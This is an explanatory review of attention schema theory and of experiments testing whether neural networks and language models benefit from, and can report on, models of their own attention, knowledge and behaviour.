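One objection to attention schema theory is that good control may not need an explicit model. The spotlight example partly supports this objection. With a fixed target, moving the spotlight a third of the apparent distance to the target works as well as keeping an estimate of the spotlight's position. A jumping target doesn't strictly require a separate estimate either. The system could move the spotlight by the change in the target's position plus a third of the distance from the reading to the old target. This gives exactly the same moves as keeping an estimate, because the old target is already the best guess of where the spotlight was before the reading arrived.

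That shortcut fails if the spotlight can move at most 10 units per step. After the target jumps 30 units, the spotlight takes several steps to arrive. In the meantime, neither the old target nor the new one is a good guess of its position, so the system needs some record of how far it has moved. Graziano and Webb expect the brain to have a schema for a similar reason, because attention is complex and variable and outside events constantly disturb it. These difficulties make an explicit model likely to be useful, but they don't show that one is necessary. Experiments that train artificial networks with and without such a model test its usefulness more directly.

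### Attention without awareness

If awareness reflects the contents of an attention schema, people should find it harder to control attention drawn by something they aren't aware of. Their schema would be missing that pull, like the spotlight system's estimate when it leaves one out.

In a 1997 experiment by McCormick, a target usually appeared on the opposite side of the screen from a brief cue. When participants saw the cue, they identified targets faster on the opposite side. When they missed it, they were faster at the cue's own location, as if their attention were stuck there. In 2006, Tsushima and colleagues had people pick out digits from a stream of letters while dots moved in the background. Performance was worst when 5% of the dots moved together, too few for people to discriminate their direction. At 20%, the motion was visible and no longer detectably impaired performance. Lowering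 the dots' contrast raised both the percentage needed to discriminate the motion and the percentage that interfered most.

From experiments like these, Graziano concludes that awareness of a stimulus is necessary for controlling attention to it. But Thorat and Chopra (2026) point out in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* that McCormick's participants may have had better information about the cues they saw, which could itself explain their better control. This explanation is less plausible for the dots result, since the stronger signal did less harm. Even there, a strong signal could produce awareness and also trigger suppression of the distractor, without one depending on the other. Tsushima and colleagues proposed an explanation that doesn't need a model of attention, in which weak motion activates visual areas without sufficiently engaging the prefrontal areas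 that suppress distractions.

Awareness also accompanies abilities other than control of attention. Thorat and Chopra describe a 2011 study of GY, a man with damage to his visual cortex who could discriminate objects in the blind part of his visual field while rarely reporting that he saw them. The researchers adjusted the contrast until he was about equally accurate in both parts, at 76% in the normal field and 79% in the blind one. He reported seeing the stimuli on 43% of trials in the normal field and 3% in the blind field. When he could bet money on his answers, his bets correlated more strongly with his accuracy in the normal field (0.52) than in the blind field (0.30). Theories that explain awareness as the brain monitoring its own perceptions fit this finding at least as well as a theory about attention does.

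Supporters of attention schema theory reply that these theories need not compete. Global workspace theory, for example, explains consciousness as information becoming available across the whole brain. Graziano and Webb accept that the brain combines information widely, but add that it must first compute the information that it is aware of something. Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues set out to reconcile the theories in *Toward a standard model of consciousness* (2019). But compatible theories can predict the same results, and those results would not favour one theory over another. Stronger evidence for a schema would come from changing the brain's representation of its attention without changing the attention itself or the stimulus.

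### From a schema to a claim of awareness

Graziano uses two principles to explain why people claim to be aware. The first is that nobody can believe or claim something unless their brain contains information that represents it. A person who insists that an apple is on the table must have information depicting an apple, even if there is no apple. Similarly, anyone who claims to have subjective experience must have information depicting subjective experience.

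The second principle is that the brain's models are never fully accurate. The visual system represents white light as bright and colourless, although it is a mixture of wavelengths, and people who have lost an arm may still feel it there. An attention schema likewise represents a real process but omits its physical basis. If the brain's speech systems can use the schema, the person will describe something inside them that seems to have no physical parts but takes hold of objects and enables them to act. Graziano argues that this is what people describe when they claim to be conscious.

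Critics may object that this explains why people say they are aware but not why they are aware. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished the hard problem of why brain processes come with experience from the meta-problem of why people think they have an experience that is so hard to explain. Graziano (2019), in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, presents the theory as an answer to the meta-problem. He acknowledges that it can't explain how a feeling emerges from the brain, and he rejects the demand that it should. In his view, someone who makes this demand takes a simplified model literally, like a detective who sees a police sketch and looks for a flat man made of graphite. But he also thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the model as an empty illusion, because it depicts something real, which is attention.

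The comparison doesn't show that experience is one of the things this model gets wrong. A sketch can be wrong about what a man is made of and still show his scar accurately, so even if all the brain's models are inaccurate, the claim about experience needs a further argument. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) treat the theory as an account of access consciousness, meaning the information a person can reason with and report. They leave aside phenomenal consciousness, or what an experience feels like, although they note that Graziano has questioned this distinction. The claim that a schema helps control attention doesn't depend on who is right about this.

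### Would a transformer's attention count?

A transformer head uses its attention strengths without needing to represent them anywhere else, so transformer attention is not itself an attention schema. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) adds the schema as a separate module. The researchers fed the output of a transformer's attention into this module and trained the network to predict its own attention. The network also used the module's output to adjust that attention.

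*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists properties that would indicate consciousness in an AI system according to various neuroscientific theories. The property for attention schema theory is "a predictive model representing and enabling control over the current state of attention". A later head that only reacts to what an earlier head brought in doesn't meet this condition, because it may respond to the content without representing the attention. A record of attention strengths that the network never uses doesn't meet it either.

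In a language model, the schema could be a few directions in the stream that summarise where the heads in layers 1 to 50 attended. Later heads would use this summary to determine where they attend next. An experimenter could test this by changing the summary without changing the earlier attention. If the later heads use the summary as a description of attention, they should correct for a shift that never happened, just as a person with a wrong body schema reaches past the cup. In the spotlight example, adding 6 units to the estimate just before a move would make the spotlight land about 6 units off in the opposite direction.

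Passing this test would meet the indicator, but it wouldn't prove that the model was conscious. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues that we should remain undecided even about an AI with every property on such lists. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that, under attention schema theory, a system with an attention schema might say it feels like it has a mind focusing on the user's words, and this would be a truthful report of the schema's contents. A language model without a schema could produce the same sentence, because its training text is full of people describing their awareness. By Graziano's first principle, the information behind the sentence must be somewhere in the network, but it could have come from that text. The sentence is better evidence of a schema if it changes when an experimenter alters the model's representation of its attention and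 leaves the text the same.

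## Do artificial networks work better when they model themselves?

In most experiments that compare networks with and without a model of their own attention, the network with the model did better. The model's own contribution is harder to establish, because adding the model often also adds inputs, weights or a training goal.

### Steering a spotlight in a game of catch

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a small network to play catch. A black ball falls down a 10 × 10 pixel grid in ten steps, and the network moves a paddle along the bottom to catch it. At each step, every pixel above the bottom row, except the ball's, has a 50% chance of turning black, which hides the ball almost completely. A movable 3 × 3 spotlight removes all the noise inside it. The spotlight starts on the ball, and the network has to keep it there even though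 the ball changes direction at an unpredictable moment.

The attention schema is a second 10 × 10 grid on which a black square marks the spotlight's current position. It contains no information about the ball. The game program supplies the schema, so the network only has to learn to use it.

The network gained half a point for each step the ball was in the spotlight and lost half a point for each step it wasn't, so the highest possible tracking score was 5. It gained 2 points for a catch and lost 2 for a miss. After 150,000 training games, five networks with the schema averaged about 3.5 for tracking and 0.8 for catching. Five networks trained with the second grid blank reached only about 0.4 for tracking. Blanking the grid after training also greatly reduced both scores.

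The comparison networks had just as many weights, since the blank grid was still connected. Wilterson and Graziano also argue that they had enough information, because the spotlight is the only patch of the picture without noise. But noise can produce similar patches. Ten of the 512 possible patterns in a 3 × 3 square have at most one black pixel, so about 2% of purely noisy squares look like a spotlight, and the real one could be in any of 64 places. The networks' memory of earlier frames could help them tell the real spotlight from the false ones, but this takes computation. The schema therefore added usable information, even if it added little information in the ordinary sense. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that a larger network or longer training might have made the schema unnecessary.

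### A schema that the network makes itself

*Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (Piefke, Doerig and colleagues, 2024) used a similar game but did not wire the second grid to the spotlight. The network moved the black square itself and received no reward for keeping it in line with the spotlight. The table gives the network's average scores with 50% noise.

| Second grid | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
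|---|---|---|
| Network moves the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square always copies the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Square moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Grid removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| No second grid during training | −0.39 | −0.84 |

To find out what the square represented, the researchers trained another network to work out the spotlight's position from it. This network was right 61% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. It was still right 40% of the time when the square moved at random, because the square and the spotlight start in the same place and both move down one row per step. The noisy picture alone gave 60% accuracy, and the picture and the square together gave 81%.

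The learned schema therefore gave only partial information about the spotlight's position, yet the network played as well with it as with an exact copy. A self-model can be lossy even about the one quantity it describes without hurting performance, if the system can get the missing information elsewhere.

The schema helped most at 50% noise and less at lower and higher levels. At 100%, every pixel outside the spotlight is black, so the spotlight's position is obvious from the picture. The researchers trained only one network per noise level, so the exact shape of this relationship is uncertain. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in robots that learn models of their own bodies. The advantage of a self-model over direct learning rose with the number of independent ways a robot could move (R² = 0.90). In both cases, the self-model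 was most useful when the system would otherwise have had trouble keeping track of itself.

Unlike the networks in the earlier game, this one had no memory of previous frames. The square was one of the few places where it could record its past moves, so some of the benefit may come from having any memory at all. Piefke and colleagues suggest that a network with built-in memory might develop its own record and need the grid less.

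### Teams of networks

According to attention schema theory, a model of one's own attention should also help in understanding the attention of others. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a model helps teams of networks cooperate. In one game, each network sees part of a map, and the team loses a point for every ghost in any member's view. In another, two networks clean a maze together.

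The experiment compared five arrangements. The baseline had only attention. Three others added a recurrent module, which carries information from one step to the next, before, after or alongside the attention. In the fifth, the recurrent module served as a schema. It learned to predict the attention mechanism's output and produced a mask that switched off individual attention scores.

The schema arrangement earned the highest rewards in both games, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. Variants that kept the schema's modules and training goal but applied the mask to the network's actions or the attention output, instead of the attention scores, did worse. This suggests that the benefit depends on controlling attention and not just on having the extra parts. However, a variant that based its actions on the predicted attention output was also among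 the best. The team didn't test whether the schema could predict the attention of other networks.

Farrell and colleagues tested this more directly with a version of the same design. They trained networks to sort images into two categories and recorded the networks' attention scores. They then retrained the last part of other networks to distinguish these recordings from scrambled versions. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

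| | Judging network has a schema | Judging network has none |
|---|---|---|
| Judged network has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Judged network has none | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema made a network somewhat better at judging attention, but it mainly made the network's own attention easier for others to recognise, perhaps because learning to predict its own attention makes a network's attention more regular. Another possible reason is that the mask sets some attention scores to zero, which might make scrambling easier to detect even if the network had learned nothing about its own attention. Testing a network with a mask but no training in self-prediction would help to separate these explanations.

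In a third experiment, two networks coloured the same picture. Each chose its pixels without seeing the other's current choice, and their shared reward rose for newly coloured pixels and fell when their choices overlapped. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the partner had learned to predict the network with the schema, but a network that colours few pixels is also easier to avoid.

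The schema did not improve image classification, either on the original categories or after retraining on new ones. Farrell and colleagues take this as evidence that added complexity doesn't explain their results. This finding makes it unlikely that the extra modules improve the network in general, but they could still help specifically with attention patterns without serving as a self-model.

### Compressing a transformer's attention

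In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) added a module that compresses a transformer's attention scores before the transformer uses them. The module replaces the compressed scores with the closest code in a learned list, reconstructs the scores from that code and adds the result to the originals. Most lists had between 64 and 1,024 codes. Specifying one of 128 codes takes only 7 bits, so each code is a very coarse summary of the scores.

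The image experiments used comparison networks widened until the total number of weights was almost equal. The table shows accuracy on image data where an extra input specified which of two or more tasks the network should perform.

| Data | Comparison network | Best of three schema versions |
|---|---|---|
| Equilateral triangles | 78.66% | 96.71% |
| Questions about coloured shapes | 63.15% | 73.23% |
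| Handwritten digits | 96.78% | 97.35% |
| Photographs and house numbers | 85.94% | 86.58% |
| Eye diseases | 83.44% | 83.46% |

Only the first two gains are large. Comparing the best of three versions with a single baseline also favours the schema. On the eye images, the other two versions did worse than the baseline, at 75.60% and 79.32%. When images were altered to mislead the network, the schema improved accuracy on all four datasets under one method of attack, but under another it reduced accuracy on one dataset at every strength tested.

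The researchers also added the module to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. The gains were below one percentage point on five of six datasets. On the sixth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.4%. According to their description, the comparison model's last layer started from random weights, while the schema model kept its pretrained ones. That difference alone could explain gains of this size.

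Unlike the comparison networks, the schema networks were also trained to reconstruct their attention scores accurately. Forcing the scores into a small number of codes may also help by filtering out noise, whether or not the network uses the codes as a description of its attention.

### Becoming easier to predict

A network trained to predict itself can also change what it has to predict. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave networks extra outputs that had to match the activations of some of their own hidden neurons. Training minimised

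w₁ × (classification error) + w₂ × (average squared error of the self-prediction),

where w₁ and w₂ set the importance of the two tasks. A network can reduce the second term by predicting its activations more accurately or by changing them so that they are easier to predict, and training adjusts the weights responsible for both.

The researchers measured the networks' complexity in two ways after removing the extra outputs. The first was the standard deviation of the weights in the final layer. If many of these weights are close to zero, some inputs have almost no effect on the layer's output.

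The second measure, the real log canonical threshold, is roughly an effective number of parameters. It is based on the set of weight settings near the trained one whose error is higher by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the threshold. With two weights x and y and an error of x² + y², the set is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the error is x² and y has no effect, the set is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A lower value means the network's performance depends on fewer of its weights, or less sharply on them.

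Self-prediction lowered both measures on handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews, with ten networks in each condition. Premakumar and colleagues show the size of the reductions only in graphs. Giving self-prediction more weight lowered the threshold further in all three tasks, except in the two smallest digit networks, which failed to learn their main task at the two highest settings. The final-layer weights followed the same pattern for reviews and mostly for digits, but not for photographs. Self-prediction made the networks simpler, but their classification accuracy usually stayed about the same or fell slightly. It rose a little on the reviews.

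Any additional prediction task might simplify a network, and the experiment had no comparison with an unrelated one, such as predicting the activations of a different network. In the digit and review networks, the output layer read the same hidden layer it had to predict, so it could in principle have copied every value exactly. It is interesting that the networks became simpler, since they could have succeeded without doing so. The threshold is also difficult to estimate, and the researchers chose their sampling settings partly by judging the shape of the resulting curves.

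If self-prediction does simplify networks, the argument from size needs a qualification, because a network can narrow the gap between itself and its self-model by becoming simpler, even if the self-model can hold no more than before. For example, a complete description of the activity in a layer of 512 neurons needs 512 numbers if the neurons all vary independently. If training makes them all depend on the same ten quantities, ten numbers and a fixed rule are enough.

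Simplification cannot shrink a description of the weights below the information stored in them, so it could help more with describing activations and behaviour. Other networks recognised a network's attention more easily when that network had a schema, which fits this idea, although the mask may also be responsible. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that self-modelling might help animals cooperate by making them more predictable to one another, but they experimented only on single networks.

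### Good prediction without a readable self-model

A network can also account for the effects of its own actions without having a readable record of them. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) studied a recurrent network with 192 units that predicts four noisy, wave-like signals. The network's action, a number *a*, adds 2*a* to the first signal, so the network has to account for its action to predict well.

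Ye tested whether a simple linear readout could tell from the network's state that it had recently acted, meaning within the 50 steps after an action stopped. The readout detected only 12.3% of these moments, even though part of the training had directly rewarded the network for marking them. Making the actions stronger raised this by 1.9 percentage points, and a more complex readout did worse. Ye then gave the network one more input, a running trace of its recent actions:

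new trace = 0.95 × old trace + 0.05 × |a|

Detection rose to 56.5%. But in a separate experiment, the trace made almost no difference to how much knowing the current action improved prediction. Giving a predictor the action lowered its error by 80.7% with the trace and 81.1% without it.

The encoding gap is Ye's term for the difference between using an action and representing it. The gap could arise because a predictor only has to add 2a to its forecast to allow for its action. This takes a single fixed weight, and nothing in the network has to represent "I acted". Similarly, the optimal regulator's only model of the jolts to a spotlight was a minus sign. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a network has a self-model its other parts can read.

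The experiment shows less about self-representation in general. Each action affects the signal immediately, so remembering the action after it stops does little to improve the network's predictions. The trace also supplies nearly the same information that the readout is meant to recover. Fifty steps after an action stops, about 8% of the trace remains. The improvement shows that the network can retain a record it is given, but not that it has learned to observe itself. The task involved predicting the effects of actions rather than choosing actions to reach a goal, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about control.

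Representing a current action was much easier. After training, a readout identified with 95.3% accuracy whether the network was acting. Accuracy was 91.9% in a comparison network, where random numbers with similar statistics replaced the network's own actions. After another 5,000 steps without the training signal for this task, accuracy was 94.9% in the original network and 53.9% in the comparison network. Ye concludes that a self-representation lasts only if it is useful for prediction. But the weights were frozen during those steps, so the comparison network could not have unlearned anything. Its readout may have worked only while training kept adjusting it. Most of Ye's results also come from a single run.

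### Was it the self-model?

The table summarises how well each comparison isolates the self-model.

| Experiment | Same number of weights? | Same training goals? | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilterson and Graziano | Yes | Yes | The schema supplied the spotlight's position without noise |
| Piefke and colleagues | Yes, when only the square's moves were randomised | Yes | The square served as a memory |
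| Liu and colleagues | Roughly, for variants that applied the mask elsewhere | Yes, for the same variants | The advantage was small and preliminary |
| Farrell and colleagues | No | No | The mask changed the attention patterns |
| Saxena and colleagues | Nearly, for images | No | Compression filtered out noise |
| Premakumar and colleagues | Yes, after removal of the extra outputs | No | Any side task might simplify a network |
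| Ye, action trace | Nearly | Yes | The trace supplied the answer |

Researchers built most of these self-models into the networks by hand, either as an input or as a module with its own training goal. The main exception is the movable square, and even there the researchers supplied the grid and the square. The experiments show that small networks can benefit from a self-model, but they give little evidence that ordinary training would produce one. Later papers have also overstated some of the results. For example, Premakumar and colleagues write that a schema "greatly improves performance" in the team games, but Liu and colleagues found only a marginal advantage there.

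Better comparisons could give both networks the same modules, the same number of weights and an extra training goal of the same strength, and vary only what the modules predict. One network would predict its own attention, and the other would predict attention recorded from a different network looking at the same images. The two targets would have to be about equally difficult to predict. If the network that predicts its own attention still did better, extra capacity and extra training could not explain the difference.

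Experimenters could also change the schema without changing the attention, as in the test suggested earlier for language models. In the game of catch, moving the square one column to the right should make the network steer the spotlight too far to the left. Blanking the grid or randomising the square shows only that the network relies on the grid.

Researchers could also repeat the experiments with larger networks and longer training. The schema in the game of catch helped networks with three layers of 200 neurons, which may have been too small to find the spotlight in the noise. If the advantage disappeared in larger networks, the schema would be a shortcut for systems with little computing power. If the advantage remained when attention was hard to track in any other way, the theory's argument about control would have much stronger support.

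## Which summaries of themselves do language models learn?

Most of the networks in those experiments had a grid, a module or an extra output reserved for a self-model. An ordinary language model has none of these, so any summary of itself must share the limited room in the residual stream with everything else. A summary is worth that room if it takes few bits, predicts something useful to the network and is ready before the network has to use it. Training must also reward the behaviour that the summary improves. "I can answer this question" is a good candidate because it takes at most one bit and could prevent many wrong answers.

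### How much one bit can do

Suppose a model would answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the other 400 wrongly. A flag in its stream marks each question as answerable or not, and the model declines the ones marked unanswerable. In the table, the flag is wrong equally often for both kinds of question.

| Questions the flag misjudges | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right minus wrong | Information in the flag (bits) |
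|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 0 | 600 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 540 | 40 | 500 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 480 | 80 | 400 | 0.27 |
| A third | 400 | 133 | 267 | 0.08 |
| No flag, model always answers | 600 | 400 | 200 | 0 |

The last column gives the mutual information between the flag and whether the model can answer. Even a perfect flag carries slightly less than 1 bit, because the two kinds of question are not equally common. A flag with about half as much information prevents 360 of the 400 wrong answers and loses only 60 right ones.

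Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the least information that a description needs if it may contain a certain amount of error. For a yes-or-no fact, the minimum is

R(D) = H(p) − H(D),

where p is the share of answerable questions, D is the share the flag misjudges (less than both p and 1 − p), and H(p) is the average uncertainty in bits about a fact that is true with probability p. With p = 0.6, the minimum is 0.50 bits for 10% errors and 0.25 bits for 20%, so the flags in the table are close to the limit.

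A longer self-description would hardly improve this decision. A list of the active neurons in Llama 3.1 405B might take half a million bits, but it could contain at most 0.97 bits of information about whether the model can answer.

The flag's value depends on how training scores answers. If training doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model that always answers scores as well as one with a perfect flag and better than one with an imperfect flag. Training that counts only right answers therefore doesn't reward a model for acting on the flag.

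### Where a correct self-report can come from

A model can describe itself correctly without reading its own state. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says it is bad at three-digit multiplication. The model may have stored this as a fact after a lot of negative feedback on such problems in training, and another model with the same feedback could draw the same conclusion. It could also infer from the length of the numbers that the problem is hard, as any observer could. Alternatively, it could judge from its activations that the current calculation is going badly, which would mean reading its current state.

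Singh and colleagues show how easily inference from the input can look like a fresh reading of the model's activations. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from examples to sort sentences into groups that the researchers had defined using the model's own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could sort the sentences at least as well from the word embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them. When they defined the groups by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the larger group.

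Comparing a model's self-reports with another model's predictions about it can rule out the possibility that the reports rest only on inferences any observer could make. Changing the model's state or behaviour and checking whether its report changes to match can help to show whether the report draws on the model's current state or on a stored fact.

### Knowing whether one knows

The best-known early study of this question, Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), tested models with up to 52 billion weights in two ways. In one, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In the other, the researchers trained an extra output to estimate, before the model answered, the probability that it would answer correctly. They called this estimate P(IK), where IK stands for "I know".

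*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026) distinguishes between sensitivity, or how well such estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, and calibration, or how closely they match the actual chance of being right. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was somewhat sensitive but poorly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion. It also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, although training had used only questions on their own. This shows that P(IK) wasn't just a stored list of familiar questions, but an outside observer could also tell that the document would help.

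Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, but the effect was small. P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, may have mostly reflected how hard a question was in general.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for a summary of which names the models can recall facts about. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active almost exclusively on one group. The best features distinguished known from unknown names across all four types. A feature for unknown names was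 active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine", and a feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

These features affect what the model does. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-weight chat model made it refuse nearly all of the 100 questions of each type. Removing that feature's direction from the weights that write to the stream greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model more likely to invent facts about made-up people. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight model.

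The summary also forms early enough to affect how the model retrieves facts. In the smaller model, the features separate known from unknown names best from about layer 9 onwards, while two of the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name are in layers 18 and 20. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name. The base model already had these features before chat training taught it to refuse, so that training probably reused an existing summary.

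The network computes these features anew for each name, but they could represent that the name is unusual rather than that the model can't recall facts about it. The two usually coincide, because a model learns little about names that are rare in its training text. Researchers could separate them by training a model on many texts that mention a name without saying anything about its owner. If the "unknown" feature stayed active for that name, that would support the self-model interpretation.

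The summary affects the model's refusals much more than its explicit reports about its knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, the smaller model still leaned towards "yes", and changing the features shifted this answer only slightly.

In an older chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.732. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher on the feature than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a flag based on this feature would misclassify about a third of the answers. The feature is also active on other sentences, such as one about a fire whose cause is under investigation. It may therefore represent missing information in general. The model may also use it to track its own errors, or the feature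 may only be correlated with them.

Readouts trained for this purpose can do better. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear readout at the end of a programming prompt predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. The readout's AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. By the same conversion, the readout would misjudge about 20% of cases.

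Such results don't show that the information is specific to the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.758 for predicting success from activations 48 tokens into the model's reasoning, in cases where it had not yet stated an answer. Surface features of the text gave only 0.515, but a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text did about as well as the activations. The activations still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which the question's difficulty cannot explain.

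### When another model can tell just as well

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain private information about its own correctness. They gave the same questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, then trained linear readouts to predict whether each model answered correctly, using either its own activations or another model's.

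On the full set of questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also found none when language models judged one another's answers. But Ashuach and colleagues noticed that their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so an internal sign that one model can't answer usually predicts the other model's failure too.

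They then tested the same readouts only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's activations did. This advantage held for every pair of models and every factual dataset, and it grew in later layers, as would be expected if it came from retrieving facts. They found no advantage in mathematics.

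This selection probably exaggerates the advantage. On these questions, any private sign in the other model misleads the readout by pointing to the wrong answer. But if neither model had private information, both readouts could use only the question's general difficulty. The result therefore supports the idea that predictions about factual questions use a fresh reading of whether the fact is available, while predictions about mathematics may need only what other models can infer from the problem.

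### Reports of trained dispositions

A disposition such as a taste for risk affects many answers, so a single summary of it could be useful in many situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices without labelling them as such. When asked about themselves in a new conversation, the models described the tendency they had acquired. A model trained to write insecure code could also describe its code as insecure.

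*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) suggests that the original training text may already link insecure code to descriptions of dangerous behaviour. Fine-tuning on such code could then make the model more likely to give those descriptions. Its report would be correct, but it would come from a stored association and not from the model examining its own behaviour.

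In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made such associations unlikely by training models to have random preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100 for features like floor area and ceiling height. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per decision-maker without showing them the weights.

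The researchers used 50 new choices for each decision-maker to work out how heavily the models weighed each feature. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each one. The table shows the correlations between the reported weights and those the models used.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, without the trained preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
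| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained each model on the correct weights of half the decision-makers and tested it on the other half, so it could not just repeat weights it had seen. This training also helped with decision-makers for whom the models had not been taught special preferences, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could account for some of that accuracy, because the preferences in these cases were no longer random.

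The summaries are coarse. If the weights followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 would require only about a quarter of a bit per feature, and a correlation of 0.75 would require about 0.6 bits. That much information is enough to convey roughly which features matter to the choice and in which direction.

When the models reported the weights, they had made no choices in that conversation from which to infer them. But they might have stored a description such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings" during fine-tuning and used it both to choose and to report. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. An experimenter could test this by altering the activations that control the choice and checking whether the reported weights also change.

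Models are less accurate about their ordinary tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict how often they would show certain behaviours in evaluations. The average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04 when the models had only an abstract description and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. With a record of its own past behaviour, a model reached 0.19, but a different model reading the same record reached 0.28. The useful information was in the record, which an outside observer could use at least as well.

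### Features of a coming answer

A model that writes one token at a time could benefit from a rough plan of the whole answer. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested whether such plans are present at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They trained small networks to predict six properties of the answer from the activations of models with 7 or 8 billion weights:

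- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning
- whether that option would be correct
- whether the model would correctly accept or reject a factual claim

Predictions of all six were better than guessing, even on a different dataset for the same task. Simple readouts were enough, with accuracy levelling off at about 8 hidden units for correctness, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for the choice of animal or option. When Dong and colleagues repeated some predictions during the answer, accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose towards the end.

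The network computes these summaries afresh for each prompt, but an outside observer could infer some of the same properties from the prompt itself. A question about why oceans matter invites a longer answer than one about a date, and a complicated maths problem usually needs more steps than a simple one. Comparing the readouts with chance doesn't rule out that they reflect only such cues. The right comparison would be with readouts from another model's activations on the same prompts, as in the study by Ashuach and colleagues.

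It is also unclear whether the models use the information. Dong and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changed the answer, so the readout might detect a by-product of processing the prompt.

The models did badly when asked to estimate the length themselves. For base models, the correlation between estimated and actual lengths was close to zero, and most chat models were only slightly better, far behind the readouts. Part of this gap may come from the test, because the chat models had to give an estimate before answering, but the actual lengths came from earlier answers written without that requirement. Even so, a model may be unable to report a summary that a small readout can extract.

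### Predicting one's own output

Binder and colleagues tested self-prediction with short answers. In one conversation, a model might have to complete a sequence of animals, and in another, say what the second character of its completion would be. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same examples. Both models predicted the first model's behaviour on new datasets.

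| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More training examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. A difference in general ability can't explain both results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. The advantage also remained when the researchers matched the variety of answers before and after training, so it did not arise simply because training made the models easier to predict.

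Two further tests suggest that the models did more than recall stored facts about their behaviour. In one, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model. The training data contained no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its answers changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

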